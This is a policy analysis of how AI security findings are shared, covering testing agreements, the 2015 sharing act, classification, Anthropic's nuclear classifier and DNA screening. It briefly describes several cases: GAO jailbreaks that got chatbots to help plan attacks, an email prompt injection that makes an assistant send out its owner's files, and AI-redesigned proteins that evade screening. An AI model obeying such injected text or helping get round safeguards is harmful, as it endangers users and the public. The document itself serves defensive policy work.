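### From developers to governments

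The Forum's founding mandate includes sharing information with governments, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how to do this. Meanwhile, developers deal with governments one at a time, largely through testing agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements with CAISI since August 2024, as MeriTalk reports, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), CAISI renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

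Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after their public release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. With safeguards in place, a model that refuses to attack a mock network looks harmless, even if it could help someone who bypassed the refusal. Tests of versions without safeguards show what such a person could achieve, but they are much weaker evidence of what an ordinary user would get from the released version.

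The developer can act on a bad result directly, for instance by strengthening safeguards or delaying the release, but a water utility can't respond until someone tells it what to watch for. As announced, the agreements are for evaluations and research, so the government must decide separately whether to pass a result on to the people at risk.

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives three other bodies, CISA, the Treasury Department and the National Security Agency, joint responsibility for a classified testing process, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. Developers are to submit advanced models to the government for review up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Several US agencies may therefore hold findings about the same model, and a utility's usual contact may work for none of them.

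CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press report that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has run it since. Voluntary agreements depend on companies trusting the officials who receive their secrets, and such frequent turnover makes that trust harder to build.

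Even a well-run channel is of little use if officials ignore what comes through it. Meserole argues that the hacking abilities of models like Mythos shouldn't have surprised policymakers, because public evidence had been building for almost two years. In 2024 an AI agent built for a US military research contest found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In spring 2025 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the leading models of the time to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and that summer Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found about 20 more. The three efforts were too different to form a trend line, and the Forum's members have an interest in presenting new abilities as unsurprising. But anyone could have read about all three at the time without access to confidential tests.

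### From governments to the public

Publishing findings gets them to people outside any information-sharing channel. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't install a fix on downloaded copies. CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models were therefore warnings as well as test reports. A company considering building a product on one of these models could read the evaluation and choose another model or add its own protections.

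CAISI's neutrality is open to question because it belongs to the Commerce Department, and its agreements with American developers follow a national plan titled *Winning the Race*. A poor result for a Chinese model serves that plan whether or not the result is correct. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it and repeat the test, provided that CAISI publishes its tasks and settings. Checking the results for a closed American model is much harder, especially if CAISI tested a version without safeguards that the public never gets. So when a report compares the two, there is reason to trust the Chinese model's absolute results more than its measured distance behind the leaders.

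CAISI then stopped publishing. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed another outlet's account, based on several unnamed people, that the administration had ordered CAISI to end its public reports on the capabilities of leading models. The evidence for the order is second-hand, but the halt in publication is well documented, and by August members of Congress were asking about it. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings out of deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closer contact with the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

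This second worry is about leniency towards American companies, while the first was about harshness towards Chinese ones. Publishing the methods and results would help with both, because outsiders could then see whether CAISI applied the same standard to everyone.

Britain has continued to publish findings, including UK AISI's Zero Energy tests of OpenAI's models in December 2026, so an American utility could learn from UK AISI what the newest American models can do.

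### From government to infrastructure operators

Power companies, banks and water utilities mostly need advice on what to do, and CISA is the US agency set up to give it. Its AI playbook, published in January 2025, is for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership of companies, US agencies and foreign governments that CISA runs. CISA designed the playbook to show members how to voluntarily share information about security incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and to tell them what the agency will do with that information.

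The process needs experienced people at CISA, and many of them have left. The Trump administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Cybersecurity Dive puts the losses at more than a thousand people, including key experts in AI security. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites an industry source who complained that companies now found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with at CISA. This is one anonymous person's view, but it is consistent with the staffing figures and with a warning in the Forum's brief that information fails to reach the right people when nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, insisted in June that the agency was ready for its part in the new executive order.

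Since then the government has added more bodies. In July CISA created ANCHOR-CI, a framework of councils through which infrastructure owners and officials can discuss threats and advise the Department of Homeland Security. Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that the framework will initially run for two years. It builds on a 2006 arrangement that, as Andersen had pointed out, never explicitly covered cybersecurity. The same month, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon run together.

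In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in it. Four weeks later the agency was still absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with operators without CISA. That seems likely, because CISA already has the contacts, even if it has lost many of the staff who maintained them.

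At a meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed national standards for how AI developers should report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the members also looked for ways to get operators to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Almost two years after CISA published its playbook, the government was still deciding how developers and operators should share this information.

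### The AI-ISAC

Companies in the same sector exchange threat information through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. Water, finance and healthcare each have one. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across all critical sectors. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead the work, together with CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

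The AI information-sharing center probably doesn't exist yet. In February 2026 Andersen told reporters that a draft memo with several options was moving through the government and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him calling the memo "pre-decisional", meaning that nobody had yet approved a plan. As of July, CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, had published nothing newer on the subject than its report on his remarks. There appears to have been no launch announcement since then, and the task force's discussions in November suggest that officials hadn't settled the basic questions.

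The argument for the new center is that every sector uses AI. A developer who wants to warn hospitals, banks and power companies about the same capability now has to find the right contact in each sector. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. AI companies could compare threats there and brief the government on their findings, and federal agencies could then quickly alert businesses to new kinds of phishing, malware that acts on its own, or flaws in AI models.

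IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, disagrees. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* (2025) argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which to deal with first. The existing centers know their own sectors, already share information with each other through a national council, and have established ways of exchanging sensitive material with the government. Officials who have intelligence about AI threats can already share it. Meserole similarly told Congress that building on existing relationships would be faster and more effective.

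The IT-ISAC and the Forum both have a stake in whether a new center is created. The center would compete with the IT-ISAC for attention and perhaps for members, and the Forum runs its own channel. Andersen wanted to avoid copying what companies had already built, and he worried that they would set up a parallel group if the government got its version wrong.

For information about attacks, the IT-ISAC has the better argument. If criminals start using AI to write more convincing emails to hospital staff, the health sector's ISAC knows what systems hospitals run and how to word a warning for them. An AI-ISAC would have to send its alerts through the sector centers or build the same knowledge in every sector from scratch.

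The argument is less convincing for evaluation findings, because these begin inside an AI company or a government laboratory, often before the public has heard of the model. The IT-ISAC describes how information moves between the government and the ISACs, and from one ISAC to another, but it doesn't explain how a test result on an unreleased model would enter that system. In the GateLink case, the water sector's ISAC could send utilities a good alert within hours, but only after the developer thought to call it.

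A small liaison team inside an existing ISAC could pass on findings if its staff understood evaluations, knew which sectors a result affected and had a regular contact at each developer, so a new institution seems unnecessary. The hardest part would be persuading developers to tell the team about unreleased models, and a separate AI-ISAC would have the same problem.

### Who is left out

Small operators would benefit most from a timely warning but are the least likely to get one. Meserole named water, energy, healthcare and local government as sectors where poorly defended organisations are especially exposed. Skilled attackers may once have ignored a small-town utility because breaking in wasn't worth their time, but that changes as AI makes attacks easier. The June executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and calls for giving such operators access to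 defensive tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate, but these tools won't help a utility that has no one to run them.

For such a utility, the most reliable channel may be the company that made its software. If GateLink's maker can install a patch automatically, the utility gets protection without joining an ISAC or knowing about the testing. A developer therefore has good reason to contact the maker first, even when a government agency would also want the finding.

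That approach fails when the maker is a few volunteers. Much of the software that companies rely on is open source, and the people who maintain it may have neither the time nor the money to secure it, as Gold (2026) notes in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. In 2021 a flaw in one open-source program left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack. The Forum's agreement and the testing agreements are contracts between large organisations, and a volunteer maintainer has no obvious way to join either. Gold Eagle includes "open-source software partners", though the White House declined to name them.

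Other countries are also mostly outside these arrangements. The Forum's members and the five developers with CAISI agreements are all American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. The AI-ISAC plan covers only American infrastructure. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative has foreign partners, but a utility in Kenya that uses GateLink would depend on the maker's patch, its own government's contacts or whatever the testing institutes publish. CAISI's silence therefore harms foreign operators more than American ones, who have other channels to try.

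Chinese developers are also outside the agreement, although people run their open-weight models all over the world. If a Forum member found a jailbreak that also worked on one of these models, the agreement would let it warn the other five members. It would have to contact the Chinese developer separately, and its lawyers might hesitate because of export control law.

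## What does the law protect when a company shares a finding?

A company that shares security information risks a lawsuit, a regulator using the information as evidence, or a competitor obtaining it through a public-records request. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing act) to reduce these risks. Sharing under the act is voluntary, unlike incident reporting under the rule that CISA is still finishing, and a company that receives a warning takes on no new legal duty to act on it.

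*America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the ILOVEYOU virus to illustrate the problem. In May 2000, an information-sharing group for the financial industry learned of the virus hours before the government did, but didn't alert the responsible agencies directly. The virus eventually spread to an estimated 10% of internet-connected devices. The essay attributes the group's failure to alert the agencies to legal fears, but gives no evidence that this was the reason.

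### What the act covers

The act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The legal definition of an indicator is much wider than the one security teams use. It takes in any information "necessary to describe or identify" one of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance
- a security vulnerability, or a way of exploiting one
- a method of defeating a security control
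- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- malicious command and control
- the actual or potential harm from an incident
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

A defensive measure is anything that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability, such as a patch or a log-search rule. The definition excludes measures that damage other people's systems without their consent, so a program that breaks into an attacker's server and wipes it doesn't qualify.

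Both definitions depend on what counts as a cybersecurity threat. Section 650 of title 6 of the US Code now defines these terms, according to the official text on govinfo, the government's publishing site. That section defines a threat as an action "on or through an information system" that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the system or the information on it. It excludes actions that only breach a consumer product's terms of service.

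To be protected, companies must also share the information for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting computers and data. The act therefore does not protect a company that shares a finding that a model could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen.

### The protections and their conditions

| Protection | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Bars lawsuits against a private organisation for sharing or receiving the information | Information for the federal government generally has to go through the Department of Homeland Security |
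| Antitrust | Lets competitors exchange the information and help each other deal with a threat | Competitors still can't fix prices, divide up markets or discuss future competitive plans |
| Public records | Stops federal, state and local agencies from releasing the information under freedom-of-information laws | Doesn't stop a private recipient from leaking it |
| Privilege | Lets a company give the federal government information without waiving legal privilege or trade-secret protection | Doesn't apply to information it gives to other companies |
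| Regulatory use | Stops regulators from using the information to take action against a company's lawful activities | Regulators may still use it when they write rules on the security of information systems |

The liability protection also covers local governments that supply water, gas or electricity, so a town that runs its own waterworks can warn its neighbours on the same terms as a private company.

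Before sharing anything, a company must check for personal information that isn't directly related to the threat and remove any it knows is there, and it can use software to do this. It must also protect the information from unauthorised access, and recipients must respect any lawful limits the sender sets on further sharing. This last requirement gives some legal weight to the Traffic Light Protocol, which is otherwise only a convention.

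Many AI developers take their test results to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, so they could fail to meet the requirement to go through Homeland Security. A developer that emails a newly found software flaw to CAISI first may not be protected from lawsuits, although the public-records and regulatory protections should still apply. It is safer to submit the flaw through CISA's official process and then discuss it with CAISI, because the act makes an exception for follow-up conversations about information the government already has.

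### Four kinds of AI finding

A software flaw that a model finds is clearly a cyber threat indicator, because the definition explicitly includes vulnerabilities and doesn't distinguish between those found by people and by machines. In the invented GateLink case, the developer could send the malformed request to GateLink's maker and the log-search rule to the utilities with full protection. This would hold even though the model attacked only a copy, because the real product has the same flaw.

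Methods of bypassing a model's safeguards are harder to classify. The act covers "a method of defeating a security control", which could describe a jailbreak, but it defines a security control as something that protects an information system or its data. If hidden text in an email makes an AI assistant send its owner's files to a stranger, it defeats a control that protected data, so the act almost certainly applies. If a prompt gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, the safeguard it defeats protected people, and the computers running the chatbot are unharmed, so a court could easily decide that there was no cybersecurity threat. A prompt that gets a model to write ransomware falls between these cases, because the safeguard protected other people's computers.

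MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in less than 12 hours each. Two of the models gave information useful for an attack with explosives, and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid. If one AI company had discovered these methods and told its competitors, the act probably wouldn't have covered the explosives cases. Coverage of the grid cases might have depended on whether the planned attack involved computers.

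Information about an account used for hacking is mostly covered. The account's requests may show reconnaissance, the exploitation of a flaw or the control of infected machines, all of which are on the list. The main difficulty is personal data. A company can share an email address used in the attack because it is directly related to the threat. But a conversation log may also contain victims' names and passwords, which the company would have to remove because they usually aren't needed to describe the attack.

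The act is much less clear about accounts that copy a model through distillation, because the copier doesn't necessarily break into anything. If the copier only breaches the developer's terms, there may be no cybersecurity threat. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly protect the sharing of distillation indicators, including unusual query patterns and signs that several accounts are working together. This uncertainty may be one reason the Frontier Model Forum's director asked the government for guidance on the subject.

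The act probably doesn't cover a general capability score. Claude Mythos Preview's score on UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, for example, doesn't identify a vulnerability, a method or an attack. It measures what the model can do, whereas the act defines a threat as an action. A developer could argue that the score is an "attribute" of future attacks, but that stretches the wording a long way. Splitting the report is safer, because if the model used a new technique to solve some of the tasks, the description of that technique probably qualifies even if the score doesn't.

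Sharing a score is still legal in most circumstances, and few people would have grounds to sue over one. Antitrust is the bigger concern, because a developer that tells five competitors how well its unreleased model performs is also telling them about a future product. The act expressly gives no permission to exchange information about "future competitive planning", so its antitrust protection is weakest for this kind of finding, which may be where developers need it most.

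Official guidance could resolve some of these doubts. The Department of Homeland Security last updated its guidance on the act in November 2025, but according to CNAS, the guidance doesn't mention AI.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress originally passed the act with a ten-year term and let it expire on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began. The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which cites CISA's guidance. Congress ended the first lapse by extending the act to the end of January and the second by extending it to the end of September. A third extension, passed in September as part of a temporary funding bill, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

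When the act expires, companies can still share information, but the act only protects what they shared earlier. A company that shares the occasional flaw can wait out a three-day lapse, but the uncertainty is worse for a company deciding whether to build an automated system or sign a contract that will run for years.

As of early December, Congress had two obvious ways to extend the act again. One was another temporary funding bill. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that negotiators were discussing one that would last until late March, but hadn't reached a deal. If it followed the pattern of the September bill, it would carry the act along for another three months or so. The other was the annual defence bill, which House and Senate negotiators were still working on in late November, according to Banner and Backbone's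 *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

House Republicans also introduced four bills on AI and cybersecurity in November, none of which would renew the 2015 sharing act. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the bills would create a board to investigate major incidents, help agencies secure their AI agents, write one of Homeland Security's existing roles into law and bring AI specialists into CISA.

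### The proposed extension to 2035

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026. Section 1706 would extend the act through 2035. MeriTalk reports that it would also define AI and critical infrastructure, update the government's procedures and guidance for sharing, and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. The government would have to remain able to share indicators and defensive measures in real time, and to offer voluntary technical help to the organisations using them.

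A coalition of 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the section in the final bill. Its members represent banks, hospitals, energy companies and water utilities, among others. The coalition argued that AI lets attackers find and exploit flaws at machine speed, so defenders have to share information faster. It also argued that companies will share information faster only if they are sure of their legal position.

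The chief opponent is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. According to Bureaucracy Times, he insists that any long-term renewal also bar federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Senators Gary Peters and Mike Rounds have proposed a ten-year extension without such conditions. CNAS says Paul has also tried to remove the act's liability protections, which are what companies most want from it.

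When Congress first debated the act, privacy advocates objected that companies could give the government too much information. The text gives some grounds for this concern. Companies must remove personal data only if they know it is there and it isn't directly related to the threat, and the government may use what it receives to investigate certain crimes unrelated to hacking. CNAS thinks a decade of practice has largely resolved these concerns. AI could revive them, because people tell chatbots far more about themselves than a list of suspicious internet addresses would reveal.

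The defence bill has also run into disputes unrelated to information sharing. On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 to begin debate on its own version, short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats voted against it, and their leader cited military action involving Iran and the overall cost.

In January, Democrats will take control of both chambers and Senator Maggie Hassan will replace Paul as committee chair. She has promised an early hearing on the risks AI poses to homeland security and critical infrastructure. Paul will no longer set the committee's agenda, but a single senator can still slow a bill.

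Even if Section 1706 passes, it may not settle the doubtful cases. A company could have a legal definition of AI and still not know whether a chatbot's refusal to write malware is a security control, or whether distillation is a cybersecurity threat. Worked examples in the updated guidance could help. Congress would probably have to change the definition of a cyber threat indicator to cover capability scores, and it would need a separate law for findings about biology or chemistry.

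### ANCHOR-CI

The act protects information but doesn't provide a place to discuss it. CISA's new framework, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), provides one. It replaced the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which infrastructure companies and officials had met for many years.

Edwards lists four types of council. Sector councils bring together the companies and government bodies concerned with one sector, such as water. Cross-sector councils deal with threats that affect several sectors. Industry councils are for industries that don't fit the traditional sectors. Regional councils cover dangers specific to one part of the country.

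AI developers could plausibly have their own industry council, and a cross-sector council would be a natural place to discuss a model that can attack many kinds of infrastructure. In the GateLink case, the developer could explain the result to the water sector's council, whose members would know which utilities use the product and what would happen if the utilities switched it off.

ANCHOR-CI operates under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which allows the secretary to exempt advisory groups from the usual rules on open meetings. Companies can be more candid in a closed meeting, but outsiders can't check whether the councils favour the largest firms. Closing a meeting also doesn't protect a company from a lawsuit or an antitrust case, so members still rely on the 2015 sharing act for that protection. If the act expired, members could still meet, but their lawyers would have more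 reason to advise them against sharing information.

### Has the act led to more useful sharing?

CNAS argues that the act "demonstrably strengthened" American cyber defences and fuelled the growth of the ISACs. Its main evidence is a letter from industry groups saying the act helped them respond faster to large attacks. These groups know the system well, but they also benefit from the act's protections. The growth of the ISACs is hard to credit to the act alone, since the financial industry already had its sharing group at the time of the ILOVEYOU virus. The antitrust danger may also have been small before 2015, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to break antitrust law.

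Automated Indicator Sharing, the CISA programme most closely tied to the act, lets participants' computers send and receive indicators automatically, but its record is poor. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the programme had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. This was partly because a major federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns, and partly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants who would supply data.

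In interviews for an earlier report, from 2022, federal and private-sector officials also told the inspector general that most of the indicators came with too little context to act on. An internet address is of limited use to a bank if nobody explains what the attacker was doing with it. The programme is a bad fit for AI evaluation findings, which tend to be flaws and techniques that need a page of explanation.

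These results don't show that the act as a whole has failed, because the programme's figures exclude information that companies share through ISACs, contracts and personal contacts. CNAS observes that critics have used the programme's design flaws to attack the broader law.

The lapses could have provided better evidence, because for six weeks companies had to decide whether to share information without the act's protection. One legislative staffer had predicted that information flows might fall by 80 to 90%. CNAS repeats this prediction in an essay written after both lapses but gives no figure for what happened. Even a measured drop would be hard to interpret, since the first lapse coincided with a government shutdown and companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the law.

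Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the essay, runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat data. The essay warned in March 2026 that sharing would "sharply decline" without the act's protections. Bureaucracy Times reports that in October Daniel said he hadn't seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. The act was in force then, so his remark doesn't contradict the essay, but it does suggest that the repeated short extensions have done less damage than supporters feared.

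GAO's November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity drew on a multi-day meeting of experts from government, industry and universities, several of whom named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. Bureaucracy Times adds that experts saw uncertainty about liability as a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, and that the age of the 2015 law makes AI-specific threats difficult to report. GAO includes long-term liability protection among its options for policymakers. The report is good evidence of what specialists believe holds companies back, but it doesn't measure how much more companies would share if Congress followed their advice.

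The act has probably made companies more willing to share when they already had a reason to, but it can't give them a reason or make the information useful to the recipient. An AI developer that has found a software flaw is already in a good legal position to share it, so if it stays silent, the cause is more likely to be commercial caution or not knowing whom to call.

### Britain and the European Union

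Britain has no equivalent of the 2015 sharing act. Companies rely on ordinary competition and data-protection law, on contracts, and on the discretion of the NCSC. Freedom-of-information law doesn't cover the NCSC because it is part of GCHQ, the intelligence agency. The NCSC has also said it won't pass information about a company's cyber incident to the data-protection regulator without first seeking the company's consent. These protections give companies some of the reassurance that American companies get from the act, but they don't stop anyone from suing.

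The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires member states to let organisations exchange cyber threat information voluntarily. An organisation that voluntarily reports a threat to the authorities doesn't take on extra obligations. EU data-protection law also accepts network security as a legitimate reason for handling personal data. These rules don't give companies a general exemption from lawsuits or competition law.

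The American act doesn't protect companies when they share findings with foreign governments. UK AISI is part of the British government, so an American developer that tells it about a newly discovered flaw has to rely on their contract for protection.

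## How can a secret finding protect people who may not see it?

The 2015 sharing act reduces the legal risk for companies that want to share a finding, but classification can make sharing it a crime, even if it would help a hospital or a water utility. One solution is to keep the finding secret and give people a filter built from it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, did this with Anthropic to protect a chatbot. A team led by Microsoft did something similar with the software that checks orders for synthetic DNA, although its findings were not classified.

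### Clearances, need to know and tear lines

US officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its release would damage national security. To read it, a person needs a clearance at that level, which the government grants after a background investigation. The person must also have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle an engineer at one AI company to see the government's tests of a competitor's model. Her company also needs approved rooms and computers before it can store anything classified.

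The agency that produced the information can control where it goes next. If the National Security Agency (NSA) marks a report as originator-controlled, an agency that receives it must ask the NSA before passing it on. In the invented GateLink case, CISA might know which water utilities use the vulnerable login product and still have to wait for permission to warn them.

A tear line can shorten the wait. The text above the line might explain that a foreign intelligence service is looking for the GateLink flaw and how the NSA learned about the search. The text below it might read: "Intruders can log in to GateLink without a password. Turn off remote login and search your logs for this pattern." The NSA approves the lower part in advance for people without clearances, so CISA can send it out at once. This works only if the advice doesn't give away the source. If only one foreign server produces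 the pattern, publishing it would alert the server's operators that someone is watching them.

AI testing now falls partly under these rules. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a June 2026 executive order, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" and apparently leaves the definition to the classified process. Two months later, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the process were still confidential.

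In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) acknowledges a good reason for this secrecy: a public benchmark could show adversaries which exploits the government can detect. But she warns that a developer's staff may not learn how their model did if they lack clearances, and that many of the people who defend critical infrastructure will not learn it either.

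A test of Anthropic's Mythos model shows how little may reach the public. At a hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to the head of the NSA. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

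Neither account helps a defender. Government networks run plenty of commercial software, so banks and hospitals may have some of the same flaws, but they can't tell from either account. A notice below a tear line could have named the affected products and the fixes. But adversaries would have learned something from it about what the classified networks run, so the government would probably do better to send the fixes privately to the software's makers.

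### Why nuclear information can be "born secret"

Most information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but nuclear weapons information is an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, or on producing plutonium and enriched uranium, are "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates them, unless the government has declassified them. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this applies even to data a student works out from public sources. Congress took its strict approach from the wartime Manhattan Project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*.

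The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979, when the journalist Howard Morland used interviews and public material to write an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and a judge temporarily blocked publication.

Zhang and Henderson see a parallel with language models, which also combine scattered public facts. They think a court would very likely hold a developer liable if its model produced such a combination. That may be too confident, because the government dropped the *Progressive* case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional. The act's penalties also require intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to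 do so. Zhang and Henderson reply that the judge in 1979 seemed to infer reason to believe this from how dangerous the information was. A developer that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from AI would also find it hard to claim ignorance.

The doctrine complicates ordinary safety testing, because testers have to ask a model for help designing a nuclear weapon to find out whether it can provide it. If the model answers correctly, the company's logs may contain Restricted Data that its employees have no right to hold. The employees probably can't judge whether the answer is correct, and a weapons scientist can't tell them, because confirming a secret detail discloses it. The Energy Department gives private companies permits for some Restricted Data, but its rules, published in the eCFR, exclude Top Secret information and anything about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons.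 A developer that wants a reliable answer therefore needs the government to do the testing.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model's parameters could be born secret if people could extract weapons data from them. For a closed model, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret, since the developer can filter them. No court has decided this, and a developer that releases a model's weights before a ruling can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

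### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The results remain secret.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of what it called risk indicators. These are signs that a conversation is about building a nuclear weapon and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, whereas indicators in computer security are traces of an attack. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to use it. The list served as a tear line because it described what Anthropic should look for but left out the test results.

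Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign, much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA couldn't hand over classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, from which Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts to run through the classifier. The NNSA then checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of test prompts at more than 300.

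The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed account for all of its errors, which were 3.8% of the total. With 300 prompts, that would be about 80 benign prompts and 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11.

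Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would pass this test without a mistake about 45% of the time. Suppose that in real use, people have 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics and 20 of them are harmful. The same classifier would catch about 19 of the 20 but also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so reviewers would see more than 50 false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught.

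The classifier's 5.2% miss rate on harmful prompts is also hard to interpret. Misses probably aren't independent, because a phrasing that fools the classifier once is likely to fool it again. Someone who had two harmful conversations would therefore probably escape notice both times more often than the roughly 0.3% of cases expected if misses were independent. Anthropic also deployed the classifier on only part of Claude's traffic and didn't say how much. If it were half, the classifier would catch about 47% of harmful conversations, even if it performed as well as it did in the test.

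Anthropic reports that the classifier worked well on real conversations, but gives examples instead of error rates. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were entering dangerous prompts without knowing it was running. The second example is more encouraging because the red-teamers hadn't written their prompts to suit the classifier, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those prompts it missed.

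Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, and promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. It hoped that any developer could then build something similar with the NNSA. A company that accepted the offer would get a method and some advice but would still need the NNSA's cooperation.

### The DNA-screening patch

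Biologists often order genes from companies that make DNA to a customer's specification. Many of these companies use screening software to check whether an order codes for a toxin or another dangerous protein. AI tools can now redesign these proteins so that the software is less likely to recognize them, and some of the redesigned versions may still work.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the screening software detected AI-designed variants of known dangerous proteins. The researchers created more than 75,000 variants with open-source AI and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Thousands of the variants passed undetected.

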